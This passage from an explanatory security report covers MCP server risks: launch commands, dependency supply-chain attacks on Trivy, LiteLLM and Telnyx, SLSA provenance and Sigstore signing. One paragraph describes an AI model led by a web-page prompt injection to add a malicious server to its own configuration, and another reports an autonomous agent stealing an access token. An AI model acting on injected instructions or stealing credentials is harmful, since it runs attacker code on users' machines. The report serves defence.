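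Li and Gao explain that the user's configuration file gives a command and its arguments for each local server. The AI application runs that command to start the server. The application cannot tell from the command alone whether the program is an MCP server, and a program that never responds as one will already have run.

Anthropic's view is correct when the person who writes the configuration also owns the machine and understands the command. That person could run the same program from a terminal, so MCP doesn't let them do anything new. An attacker who can already change files and start programs under the user's account also gains little from the configuration file. The transport has to start a program, and the protocol has no way to check whether that program is safe.

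OX's view holds when the command comes from someone other than the machine's owner. Suppose a company offers a website for building AI assistants, with a form where customers can add a local MCP server. If the website runs the command from the form on the company's own machine, any customer can run programs there. The customer's permission is not enough, because the machine belongs to the company. The developers may not have realised that a settings field let customers run code, particularly if a library started the server.

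The same problem can arise on a personal computer. An assistant that can edit files might follow a malicious instruction in a web page and add a new server to the configuration file. Li and Gao found that AI applications can reload their servers when they detect a change to that file, so the new server's command might run without anyone restarting the application. The usual permission prompt before a tool call comes too late, because the program starts before the model can call any of its tools. A prompt protects against this only if it appears before the new program starts and shows the full command.

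Even a user who sees the full command may not know what code it will run. Many local servers start through npx, a tool that can download a package from npm and run it, so the command shows little more than the package's name. A website that lets customers start servers only through npx therefore barely restricts them. It would need to approve specific packages, versions and arguments, or run each customer's server in an isolated environment that holds no credentials belonging to the company or other customers.

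Anthropic is right that running a configured command is not in itself a vulnerability, but OX has a good case for safer libraries. A library could refuse to start a local server unless the developer has supplied a list of approved commands or explicitly turned the check off. This would slightly inconvenience people using MCP on their own machines, but it would make the danger much harder to overlook for developers building services that strangers can configure.

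## How does malicious code enter an MCP server through its dependencies?

On 24 March 2026, malware ran on an employee's Mac at the AI company FutureSearch because of an MCP server the company hardly used any more. The code editor Cursor had started the server automatically. The server depended on LiteLLM, the open-source gateway, and the server's launcher downloaded the newest release from PyPI, Python's public package registry. According to FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, attackers had uploaded that release only minutes before.

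The attackers only needed to control one package that the server used. They didn't need a flaw in the server, and its author was honest.

### Direct and indirect dependencies

A dependency is an outside package that a program needs in order to run. Suppose the developer of the file-search server lists three direct dependencies: the MCP software development kit, a library for web requests, and LiteLLM. These require other packages, called indirect dependencies, which the installer also has to fetch and which the developer may never have heard of. All this code normally runs with the server's permissions, so any one package can read the key to the file service.

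In September 2025, attackers used one maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of 18 packages on npm, the JavaScript registry. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* puts the packages' combined downloads at more than 2 billion a week. They included debug and chalk, small helper packages that many projects contain only because another package depends on them.

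Developers usually ask for a range of versions of each dependency, so that their program receives bug fixes and can share packages with other software. The installer normally picks the newest version in the range, so anyone who can publish a release can get code into the next installation. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that listed LiteLLM as a direct dependency would have accepted the malicious releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

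| What the package asked for | Example | Packages | Accepted the malicious releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any version | `litellm` | 283 (12%) | Yes |
| A minimum version | `litellm>=1.80` | 1,388 (59%) | Yes |
| A range that included 1.82 | `litellm>=1.0,<2.0` | 383 (16%) | Yes |
| A range that ended before 1.82 | `litellm>=1.0,<1.82` | 74 (3%) | No |
| One exact, safe version | `litellm==1.80.0` | 209 (9%) | No |

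An upper limit on a dependency's version blocks a malicious release only by luck, because the attacker chooses the version number. Unit 42 (2026), the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes a May 2026 attack on a family of npm charting packages. The attacker numbered the malicious releases slightly above the latest genuine ones, so a project that accepted any 2.x version would get one at its next installation.

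Installing a package can be enough to run its code. An npm package may include a script that runs during installation. LiteLLM 1.82.8 contained malware in a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware ran even if the server never used LiteLLM.

### Lock files and hash pinning

A lock file records the exact version of every package in an installation, including indirect dependencies. It should also record the digest of each package file, so that the installer can compute the digest of whatever it downloads and stop if the two don't match. With this check, called hash pinning, a later installation either gets the same files or fails. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that the common command `pip freeze` does not produce a real lock file, because it lists versions without digests.

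A lock file protects only the installations that use it. When a developer publishes a server as a package, users' installers generally read the version ranges in the package and ignore the lock file in the source repository. Users may therefore run the server with different dependency versions from those the developer tested.

Hash pinning also doesn't detect malicious files, so a developer who creates a lock file while a malicious release is available will pin the malware.

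### New code without a new configuration

Many local MCP servers start through a launcher, either npx or its Python counterpart, uvx. When the AI application runs the configured command, the launcher looks for a cached copy of the server. If it finds none, it chooses packages from the public registry that fit the version ranges, downloads them and starts the server. Any start can therefore trigger a fresh installation, even if nobody has changed the configuration.

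Requesting an exact version of an MCP server often leaves its dependencies free to change. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a case that the network-security company Corelight found on an administrator's workstation in its own lab. The configuration named one fixed release of a server, but over five weeks that release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, the library that handles login tokens and the MCP software development kit. The server's developers had published a lock file with digests, but the launcher didn't use it.

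Nothing suggests that any of these changes was malicious. But a malicious package would have had the same access as the MCP servers on that workstation, which connected to the company's firewall and ten other management systems over 1,600 times in one week.

The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, but most starts reused a prepared copy. The launcher's cache held 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days. If builds happened at random times at that rate, a malicious release that stayed available for two and a half hours would have had roughly a 6% chance of getting onto the machine. A company with 50 such workstations could expect about three infections.

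Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch packages from a public registry, either at every launch or at every installation or image build. The risks are quite different, since a server that fetches packages only at installation may then stay the same for months. The 35 servers were not a random sample. James Lagermann, who ran the test, says every administrator he has spoken to had at least one server with the problem, but he doesn't say how many he spoke to, and Corelight has a commercial interest in this.

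### From a security scanner to LiteLLM and Telnyx

The malicious LiteLLM releases were part of a campaign by TeamPCP, a criminal group that specialises in attacking developers' tools. The campaign began with Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known software flaws.

Trivy's developers used GitHub Actions, which runs a project's "workflows", or lists of build instructions. A trigger called `pull_request_target` can start a workflow when an outsider proposes a change to the code, and the workflow runs with the project's own privileges. If it runs code from the proposed change, the outsider's code gets those privileges too. Akamai (2026) reports that Trivy had a misconfigured workflow with this trigger, and that someone exploited it to steal an access token about three weeks before the main attack. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous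 agent called hackerbot-claw, not to TeamPCP.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says the company replaced its credentials around 1 March but missed some, so the attackers could still get in. At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, they used this access to change the Trivy Action, a ready-made build step that other projects include in their workflows. Those projects usually refer to it by a version tag. A tag is a label for a commit, a saved state of the source code, and anyone with sufficient rights can move the tag to a different commit.

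The attackers moved 76 of the Action's 77 version tags to malicious commits. Each commit contained the latest genuine code with one script replaced, and copied the author, date and message of the commit that the tag had pointed to before. The new script searched the build machine for passwords, keys and tokens, sent them to the attackers, and then ran the real scan. A project that had used the same version of the Action for years could lose its secrets in a build that appeared to succeed. On the same day, the attackers also moved all seven tags of a related Action and published a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4.

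Aqua gives two explanations for why the attackers left one tag, 0.35.0, alone. One is that a GitHub feature for making releases immutable protected it. The other is that the tag already pointed to the commit on which the attackers based their own, so they had no reason to move it. Only the first would be evidence that the feature works. Aqua recommends referring to an Action by its full commit identifier, which is a hash and can't be moved. This doesn't pin the version of any program that the Action downloads when it runs.

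LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy on CircleCI, another build platform. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three things that made the theft possible. The developers had not pinned Trivy, so they received the malicious version automatically. All the build steps shared one environment. That environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and container registries, so Trivy could read them.

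On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They uploaded both directly, without changing the source code on GitHub, so even a careful review of that code would not have revealed the malware. The malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for AI providers, among other secrets.

The attack would have failed if LiteLLM had pinned Trivy to an earlier version or run it on a machine without publishing credentials. FutureSearch argues that trusted publishing would also have prevented it. With trusted publishing, a named build workflow publishes the package using a short-lived identity token, so there is no stored password to steal. This is probably true of the March attack, but other attackers have since hijacked build workflows and published malware with valid provenance.

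Three days later, on 27 March, the attackers published malicious versions of the Python package of Telnyx, a communications company. According to the advisory reproduced in Averlon's *GHSA-955r-262c-33jc* (2026), version 4.87.1 was broken, but 4.87.2, uploaded 16 minutes later, worked. It is less clear how the attackers got Telnyx's publishing credentials. PyPI attributes both the LiteLLM and Telnyx releases to a token exposed through Trivy, while Telnyx (2026) said it was still investigating. The attackers could also have found the credentials in data stolen through LiteLLM.

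### Why attack a scanner and a gateway?

Trend Micro notes that security scanners need broad access to environment variables, configuration files and the memory of build machines, which often contain secrets. A scanner that opens hundreds of files doesn't look suspicious. Because thousands of projects run Trivy in their builds, one theft gave the attackers a chance to collect publishing credentials for many other packages.

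An AI gateway such as LiteLLM is valuable mainly for the keys it holds to the services behind it. Other AI software also includes LiteLLM as a library, so it ends up on many machines whose owners didn't choose it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) named MCP servers as one way people could have received the malicious releases without installing LiteLLM themselves.

Some attackers have also specifically targeted MCP users. Unit 42 found that malware in four npm packages for SAP developers, published in April 2026, collected MCP configuration files along with other secrets. In June, a related worm infected MCP-themed packages on PyPI, according to Zorz.

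### How many people were affected?

The published figures disagree, even for something as basic as how long the malicious releases were available.

| Package | Account | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| LiteLLM | FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| LiteLLM | PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
| Telnyx | PyPI | 3 hours 42 minutes | Not given |
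| Telnyx | Telnyx | 6 hours 22 minutes | Not given |

FutureSearch counted downloads in PyPI's public logs from 10:39 to 11:25 UTC, the time at which it says PyPI blocked the releases. Its count and PyPI's can both be right if the releases stayed up for longer, in which case the widely repeated figure of 40 minutes is wrong. PyPI's figure for Telnyx is well below the one calculated from the times in Telnyx's notice, which match those in the security advisory, even though PyPI runs the registry and should have the best information. It is safer to assume the longest period when checking a machine. LiteLLM tells users to check anything installed between 10:39 and 16:00.

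Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because one automated build system may download a package many times. In addition, the malware in version 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. FutureSearch counts each of the 23,142 downloads of version 1.82.8 through pip, Python's standard installer, as a separate infected environment, which is probably an overestimate.

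In August 2026 researchers obtained some of the stolen data. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes an archive of 433,909 files, in which the security company Hudson Rock linked 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. Another company, CloudSEK, counted more than 2,500 organizations, but The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) stresses that its totals are not a count of victims, because they are based on whose systems the files seem to have come from, not on whether anyone used the secrets in them. The real number could also be higher, because many files contain working passwords but nothing that identifies their owner.

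Most of this data probably didn't come from LiteLLM. GitGuardian (2026) attributed all 2,488 organizations to "one 40-minute window", but SOCRadar examined the dates in records for 2,188 organizations and found that 2,085 of them (95%) first appeared before 24 March. The earliest record is from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 22 minutes after the attackers moved Trivy's tags. The malicious Trivy scanner is the obvious explanation for the records from before 24 March.

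Companies that never installed LiteLLM should therefore check whether they ran Trivy between 19 and 24 March. Some of the stolen credentials still worked in August. The LiteLLM releases were still harmful. The attributed records are from build machines, so they may largely miss people like the FutureSearch employee, whose own computer ran the malware.

### Freezing a server, and what it costs

An administrator can freeze a server by installing it once from a lock file with digests and then starting that copy directly, without a launcher that can fetch packages. Corelight did this with five servers and also turned off their update checks. The assistants started the five servers 457 times over the next two weeks, and each server's package list always matched the one from installation day. This was expected, since the servers no longer contacted a registry for packages, but the test confirms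 that nothing else was updating them.

Frozen servers, however, stop receiving security fixes. Corelight found that when it froze one community server, 40 of the packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those packages were important for security. An administrator who freezes a server and forgets about it avoids a small risk of installing malware but leaves the server with a growing number of flaws that attackers can look up.

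Someone therefore has to be responsible for updates. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known flaws every night and, if he finds one, updates the server the next morning and records the change. This is a lot to ask of a user with one local server. Elsewhere, he recommends following the server maintainers' advice on when to update. The security consultancy Bishop Fox recommends that companies keep an internal collection of approved packages and review each new version before pinning it.

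A "cooldown" takes less work. It is a setting that makes the installer ignore releases younger than, say, three days. PyPI recommends this, and it would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM and Telnyx, which PyPI removed within hours. Cooldowns are particularly useful for people who must keep using a launcher. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations during the attack took whatever version was newest.

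A cooldown would also delay urgent security fixes, so it needs an exception for them. Dependabot and Renovate, which update dependencies automatically, make this exception by default. A cooldown also only works if somebody finds the malware before the cooldown ends. The FutureSearch employee noticed the malicious LiteLLM release because a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the Mac froze, with about 11,000 processes running. Better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for more than three days, although security researchers also scan new releases on PyPI for malware.

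FutureSearch moved to a remote MCP server after the attack. This removes the risk from users' computers but doesn't eliminate it, although FutureSearch says it does. The remote server still has dependencies, and a malicious one could steal every key that passes through the server. The main advantage is that one team can pin and check a single installation, instead of relying on every user to do so.

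Container images need the same care as packages. In March, LiteLLM's official image was safe because its developers had pinned the packages inside it. On 21 October 2026, in a separate attack, someone took over LiteLLM's release process and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, as both a package and an image. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the image tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to the malicious image for just over two and a half hours. Image tags can be moved, as Trivy's were, so an administrator who had chosen "main-stable" for safety could have downloaded malware. One who had specified an earlier image by its digest would still have received that image.

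## What does each SLSA level guarantee?

The attackers who published malicious LiteLLM releases in March 2026 had stolen publishing credentials and left the source code on GitHub untouched. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification designed to expose this kind of substitution. It helps users check whether a package or image came from the source code and build process its producer intended. The check relies on provenance, a record of how a build platform produced the file. The higher the SLSA level, the harder that record is to falsify.

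Google introduced SLSA in 2021, and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains it, according to SignPath's *SLSA Attestations*. The early draft had a single scale of four levels for both source code and builds. SLSA (2023) announced the first stable version in April 2023. It kept only the build part, as a "track" with its own levels. The current version, 1.2, followed in November 2025 and brought source code back as a separate track, as SLSA (2025) announced. Tracks for dependencies and for the machines that run builds are still drafts.

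### The Build levels

| Build level | What the producer does | What the build platform does | What the level stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Any tampering |
| 1 | Builds consistently and distributes the provenance | Generates provenance automatically | Honest mistakes | Anyone who forges the record |
| 2 | Also moves builds to a hosted platform | Also signs the provenance | Changes to the file or record after the build | A determined attacker who interferes with the build |
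| 3 | Also chooses a hardened platform | Also isolates builds and keeps signing keys away from them | Tampering during the build by other customers or people with stolen credentials | Malicious source code, bad dependencies, a compromised platform |

At level 1, the record may be incomplete and unsigned. It can still reveal that a developer accidentally released a build with changes that never reached the official repository. But an attacker can write a false record in a text editor, and SLSA's *Build* calls this level trivial to bypass.

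Level 2 requires the build to run on a hosted build platform instead of the developer's own computer. The platform's control plane, the part that starts builds and that customers don't operate, must generate and sign the provenance. Verification then fails if anyone alters the record or swaps the file. The platform must also have some protection against customers tampering with the record, but the specification sets no minimum strength for it. If a build step could break out of its container and reach the signing key, an attacker could sign a false record for any file. Level 2 therefore mainly deters people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired.

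Many MCP servers come from npm, whose built-in provenance reaches only SLSA level 2. Level 2 provenance still helps against an outsider who publishes a package under a name that a company uses internally. The outsider can't produce provenance from the company's own repository, so an installer that requires it will reject the package.

At level 3, forging the record should require a flaw in the platform that most attackers couldn't find or exploit. Users still have to trust the platform, but not every developer who can influence a build. On GitHub, developers currently reach level 3 by calling a shared build workflow instead of writing their own. The SLSA project points out that this moves the trust to whoever controls the shared workflow.

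### The isolation rules at level 3

A level 3 platform has to enforce five rules, even between builds of the same project:

- A build must not be able to access any of the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- One build must not be able to insert false entries into a cache that another build uses.
- One build must not be able to persist in, or influence, the environment of a later build. Each build therefore gets a fresh environment.
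- Two builds that run at the same time must not be able to influence each other.
- The platform must not open services that allow remote influence on a build, unless the provenance records every such interaction as an external parameter.

Without these rules, a malicious file can have provenance that correctly identifies its source code. For example, an attacker's build could replace the compiler on a shared machine. The next build would start from clean source code, and its provenance would correctly name that code, but the replaced compiler would add a backdoor.

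A build cache creates a similar risk. It stores the results of earlier build steps so that later builds can reuse them. An attacker could compile a server's login check with a setting that makes it accept everyone, then store the result in the cache for the official build to use. Cache poisoning was part of the May 2026 attack on the TanStack packages. The specification's remedy is to identify each cache entry by all the inputs that produced it, and either let only the control plane write to the cache or require level 3 provenance for each entry.

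If a project's developers mean well, these rules protect its build from outside interference, but they don't make the build instructions safe. A project can still run an unpinned tool and give it the project's credentials. LiteLLM's developers did this when they ran Trivy with access to their PyPI credentials. Those credentials belonged to the project, not the build platform, so an attacker could have stolen them in the same way if a level 3 platform had run the same build.

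The level also doesn't cover dependencies. An MCP server can reach Build level 3 while every library inside it is at level 0. SLSA's maintainers chose this because otherwise no project could reach a level until all its dependencies had, including its compiler and the compiler used to build that one. The early draft's top level required pinned dependencies and builds that fetched nothing unexpected. A future level 4 may bring those requirements back.

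### Reading a provenance record

Here is a shortened record for an invented container image of the file-search server. Real records use full web addresses instead of short names, and their digests are much longer.

```json
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "file-search-mcp",
    "digest": { "sha256": "5d1f...a3" }
  }],
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "examplebuild/container-image/v1",
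      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "example-org/file-search-mcp",
        "ref": "refs/tags/v2.3.0",
        "dockerfile": "Dockerfile"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {
          "uri": "example-org/file-search-mcp@refs/tags/v2.3.0",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "9c41...7e" }
        },
        {
          "uri": "python-base-image",
          "digest": { "sha256": "b802...1c" }
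        }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "examplebuild/hosted/v1" }
    }
  }
}
```

The **subject** identifies the finished image by its digest. The name is only a label, since anyone can give another image the same name.

The **builder identity** names the build platform, including all the software, machines and people that users must trust for the record to be accurate. A platform that offers both a strict and a looser way of building must give each its own identity, so builds from the looser one can't pass as strict. Under SLSA, this field alone is meant to determine the Build level.

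The **build type** names the template for the build and defines what the other fields mean. Here it would specify that the platform checks out the code at "ref" and follows the instructions in "dockerfile".

The **external parameters** are the choices made by whoever started the build. The verifier has to check them because an attacker might have started the build. At level 3 the list of parameters must be complete, with no hidden way for an outsider to influence the build. A short list is easier to check, so the specification recommends keeping build commands in a file in the repository. Checking the repository then covers the commands too.

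The **resolved dependencies** are files that the build fetched and the platform recorded. The first entry ties the version tag to an exact commit, which is useful because a tag can be moved to a different commit. The list need not be complete, even at level 3. The invented record includes the base image but none of the Python packages that the Dockerfile would install. The server that Corelight examined had 69 packages, and a record like this one could omit all of them. Finding which servers contain a malicious release would therefore require another source, such as a lock file or a software bill of materials (a detailed list of a program's components).

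The build itself may report the digest of its output, which is less of a loophole than it looks. If a malicious build from another repository reports the digest of the genuine file-search image, the resulting record links a harmless image to the wrong repository, and a verifier would reject it.

### Checking the record

Provenance has no effect unless someone checks it. The verifier might be the package registry, the company that runs the server or an installation tool. The verifier starts with a list of the signing keys and builders it trusts, and the highest SLSA level it accepts for each builder. A builder may advertise level 3 while a cautious verifier accepts it only at level 2.

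SLSA's *Build* assumes that the attacker can start builds and publish packages but can't change the official source code or get inside a trusted system. The checks then run in this order:

1. **Check the signature.** An attacker builds the server from a modified copy of the repository and receives a genuine record that names the copy. The attacker edits the record to name the official repository, and the signature no longer matches. Signing it again with the attacker's own key doesn't help, because that key isn't on the verifier's list.

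2. **Match the digest.** This time the attacker downloads the genuine image, adds code that steals the file-service key, and publishes the result with the original record. The signature is valid. But the altered image has a different digest from the one under "subject", so the check fails.

3. **Match the builder.** The verifier also trusts a second, weaker platform for some other packages. The attacker exploits a flaw there to produce a malicious image with a correctly signed record that names the official repository. The verifier rejects it because the file-search server should come only from "examplebuild/hosted/v1". It must also check that the signer is allowed to speak for that builder. GitHub's key, for example, can't vouch for a build on Google Cloud Build.

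4. **Match the source and parameters.** The attacker uses the correct platform but builds from "someone-else/file-search-mcp". The signature, digest and builder are all fine, and only the repository gives the attack away. A subtler attacker might use the official repository but set "dockerfile" to a debugging version that leaves out the login. The verifier has to compare this parameter too, and should reject any parameter it doesn't recognise.

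The verifier also has to reject any image without a provenance record, or an attacker could omit the record. In March, an installer that required provenance from LiteLLM's official build would have refused the malicious LiteLLM releases, even though the publishing credentials were valid.

### Where the expected values come from

The fourth check works only if the verifier knows which repository and parameters to expect. One approach is trust on first use, where the verifier accepts the first version it sees and raises an alert if a later one comes from somewhere else. This is convenient but would probably have done little against postmark-mcp. Its author controlled both the harmless versions and the malicious one, and could have built them all the same way from the same repository.

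The producer can instead announce the expected values. A user who knew that Postmark's server should come from Postmark's own repository could have rejected the impostor. But the user needs to get that information from Postmark, not from the package. The Go programming language avoids this problem by using the source repository's address as the package's name, although a user can still pick the wrong address.

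An attacker may also try to change the expected values. If the attacker can use one stolen account to add a second repository to the verifier's permitted list, a build from that repository can pass every check. The specification suggests requiring two people to approve such changes.

A registry that checks provenance when it receives a package protects all its users, even those who know nothing about SLSA. That check doesn't help if someone later breaks into the registry and replaces the package, so a company with important credentials on its MCP servers has good reason to repeat it before starting an image. Independent monitors can also check packages and publish the results, but someone still has to act when a check fails.

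### The Source track

Build provenance shows which commit a build used, but not how the code got into that commit. The Source track, added in version 1.2, covers this earlier step. Its four levels are separate from the Build levels, so a project could be at Build level 3 and Source level 1.

| Source level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The project keeps its code in a version control system |
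| 2 | The system preserves the history of changes and records who made each one, when and under which controls |
| 3 | The system continuously enforces the project's own rules, such as passing a set of tests |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch |

The attack on Trivy, which relied on moving version tags and copying author names, shows why level 2 is useful. At that level, the source platform must prevent anyone from moving release tags and must attribute each change to the account that made it, regardless of the name in the commit.

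An attacker with an administrator's account might be able to turn these protections off. The specification partly addresses this through "continuity", under which a project that disables a control loses credit for it and has to start again from a new commit. That helps only if the source platform records the gap accurately and users check for it. The levels apply only from the day a project adopts them, so they give no assurance about older code.

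Level 4 makes it harder for one person, or an attacker with one stolen account, to slip in malicious code. A developer who maintains an MCP server alone needs a second trusted person to reach this level. Even then, the two might collude, or the reviewer might approve changes without reading them or miss a deliberate flaw in one that looks harmless. The specification states that it doesn't address these threats.

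### Verification Summary Attestations

Few users will want to check the source history, build record and dependencies of every package themselves. A Verification Summary Attestation (VSA) lets them rely on someone else's check. It is a signed statement that identifies the verifier, the exact file examined, the policy applied, the result and the levels the file reached.

Suppose a company's security team checks the file-search image once and issues a VSA for it. Each machine that runs the image then checks only that the security team signed the VSA, that the digest matches, that the VSA is for the image the machine requested, that the result is "PASSED", and that the levels are high enough.

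The check on the requested image is easy to overlook. An attacker might publish a harmful package and obtain a valid VSA for it, since a package can reach a high Build level even if its author is malicious. The attacker then replaces the file-search server with that package and its VSA. The signature, digest and level all match, and only the field that gives the package's location reveals the switch.

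A VSA can also report how many dependencies reached each level. SLSA's example lists five at Build level 3, seven at level 2 and one at level 1. The counts partly make up for a package's own level ignoring its dependencies. If the field is missing, the verifier has made no statement about dependencies, so the package may still have some.

VSAs also let software vendors keep the details of their build process confidential. They are close to essential for the Source track, because the specification leaves the format of the detailed source records to each source platform, and only the summary looks the same everywhere. The drawback is that users depend entirely on the verifier, and an attacker who takes it over can issue a "PASSED" for anything.

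### The Smithery builder under the level 3 rules

Smithery's builder broke the rule that a build must not be able to access the platform's secrets, because GitGuardian's researchers could read Smithery's Fly.io token during their own build. The PyPI credentials in LiteLLM's build were not platform secrets, since LiteLLM's developers had supplied them.

The rule covers any secret of the platform, even if its purpose is to protect provenance. It therefore applies to this token, which didn't sign provenance but was particularly dangerous. There is no comparable evidence that Smithery broke the other rules. GitGuardian didn't report a poisoned cache or any influence on another contributor's build.

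Checking the provenance of the researchers' image would not have exposed the attack. If Smithery had issued provenance, an accurate record would have named the correct builder and the researchers' own repository, including the commit with the malicious setting. Every check would have passed even though the attack harmed the platform, because the researchers were entitled to submit a server and the image was what their instructions produced.

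An assessment of the platform should instead reveal the weakness. SLSA's suggested questions include how the control plane processes user-provided values and how it keeps its secrets away from builds. At Smithery, accurate answers would have exposed the unchecked folder setting and the token in the home directory. But the specification lets a platform assess itself, and a company that has overlooked a flaw may well overlook it again when answering the questions. An outside audit is better evidence, though it can also miss flaws.

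Signed provenance could have limited one use of the stolen token, which was replacing another contributor's image in the registry. A digest check before deployment would have caught such a change, provided the attacker could not access the signing key.

### What provenance never claims

Provenance identifies a package's source but doesn't show that the source is free of malicious code. For example, postmark-mcp's author could have published version 1.0.16, which contained a line that copied users' emails, with valid Build level 3 provenance. The provenance would have correctly tied the package to the commit it was built from, which might have helped investigators but wouldn't have warned users who trusted the author.

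A Build level also doesn't guarantee that the code is free of flaws. A level 3 build of lectorium-corpus-mcp would have reproduced its injection flaw exactly. Finding such a flaw takes code review or testing. Other attestations can record the results, but the Build level doesn't depend on them.

Finally, provenance covers only the build, so it can't show whether the running server has been compromised. Mittwald's attacker exploited a server that was already running, and provenance for its software could have been accurate before and after the break-in. Similarly, the commands that GitGuardian's researchers ran as root on Smithery's machines could have left the stored image unchanged, in which case its digest and signature would still match.

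## How are container images signed and checked?

A developer can sign a container image's digest, and anyone who downloads the image can then check who signed it and whether it has changed since. The check is useful only if the user knows whose signature to expect and the machine blocks any image that fails from starting.

### Tags can move, digests can't

People usually request an image by a tag, such as "latest" or "2.3.0". Whoever controls the image's repository can move a tag to a new image, as the attacker did with LiteLLM's tags in October 2026. *Image Digest*, from CNCF, the foundation behind many container projects, warns that two machines that both request "latest" may run entirely different software. Using a version number as the tag gives no extra protection, because it can be moved in the same way.

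The digest is a hash of the image's manifest, a short file that lists the digests of the image's parts, so the hash covers every part. A machine that requests an image by digest can hash what it receives and reject it if the result doesn't match. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines, uses only the digest for the download if an address contains both a tag and a digest.

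The official MCP Registry accepts entries with either a tag or a digest. The security company Zscaler lists its MCP server there under the tag "latest". Its users can get fixes without editing anything, but if an attacker took over the tag, users could get the attacker's image the same way.

A valid signature over a digest proves that the holder of a particular private key signed that exact image. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, advises developers to sign a digest rather than a tag, because otherwise they might sign the wrong image. The signature doesn't prove that the image is the newest. An attacker who can move a tag could point it back to an old image with a known flaw, and the old signature would still be valid. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), a study of signed MCP releases, describes a design that addresses this with separate signed metadata that identifies the current release.

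### Signing without a long-lived key

Traditionally, a developer creates a key pair once, publishes the public key and signs with the private key for years. The developer has to keep the private key available for every release but safe from thieves, and users need a trustworthy way to get the public key. A thief who gets the private key can sign malware until users stop trusting the key. Sigstore points out that the developer then has to distribute a new key and convince users that the announcement doesn't come from the thief.

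Sigstore's alternative is keyless signing. There is still a key, but it exists only briefly. Suppose a GitHub Actions workflow has just built the file-search image. Sigstore describes roughly these steps:

1. **Temporary key.** Cosign, Sigstore's signing program, creates a key pair in the build machine's memory.
2. **Identity token.** Cosign obtains an identity token from GitHub that names the workflow. The token's audience must be Sigstore, so a token issued for some other service won't work.
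3. **Certificate.** Cosign sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the workflow's identity. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate is valid for 10 minutes.
4. **Signature.** Cosign signs the image's digest with the private key.
5. **Log entry.** Cosign sends the digest, signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Rekor adds the time.
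6. **Disposal.** Cosign discards the private key.

The certificate expires long before most users download the image, but the timestamp in the log shows that the developer signed the image while the certificate was valid. Users therefore don't need a fresh certificate, and the developer has no old key to protect or revoke.

A person can also sign from their own computer by logging in with Google, Microsoft or GitHub. The public log may then permanently contain their email address, which some volunteers may not want.

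The MCP Registry also accepts identity tokens from GitHub as proof of who is publishing. A 2026 advisory in GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* shows why the audience rule in the second step matters for these tokens. Separate deployments of the registry software shared one audience, so someone could reuse a token meant for one deployment at another.

Keyless signing moves the main risk from the key to the account. If an attacker takes over the workflow or the developer's GitHub account, Fulcio will issue them a genuine certificate. Sigstore's *Security model* argues that such misuse is detectable because every certificate has to appear in a public log. But the developer has to watch the log for unexpected entries, and users may install the malware before the developer finds one. Users also depend on Sigstore's operators, who could misbehave unnoticed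 if no outsiders monitor the logs.

A long-lived signing key is still reasonable for a company with staff to look after it, and Docker uses one for its MCP images. Keyless signing is probably safer for a volunteer who maintains a single MCP server, because there is no key to lose or have stolen between releases.

### Whose signature?

To verify a keyless signature, a Sigstore client makes four checks:

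- The signature matches the image, using the public key in the certificate.
- The certificate comes from Sigstore's certificate authority.
- The public log contains the entry.
- The identity in the certificate is the expected one.

The user has to supply the signer's expected identity. Without it, the other checks prove only that somebody signed the image, and anyone can do that with a free GitHub account. Cosign therefore returns an error if someone runs keyless verification without specifying an identity or a pattern to match it, as one user reported on GitHub.

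Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* also instructs users to specify the issuer, the service that verified the signer's identity. An email address proves little unless the user knows which service verified it. Google and a company's own login system could both issue a token for the same address, and the user may have good reason to trust only one.

Here is a sound policy for the invented file-search server, in simplified form:

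```yaml
image: example-org/file-search-mcp
issuer: GitHub Actions
identity: example-org/file-search-mcp/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main
```

The identity names one repository, one workflow file and one branch. Chainguard, a company that sells hardened images, publishes this kind of policy for its own products.

A policy that is too loose might differ only in its last line:

```yaml
identity pattern: .*/.*/.github/workflows/.*
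```

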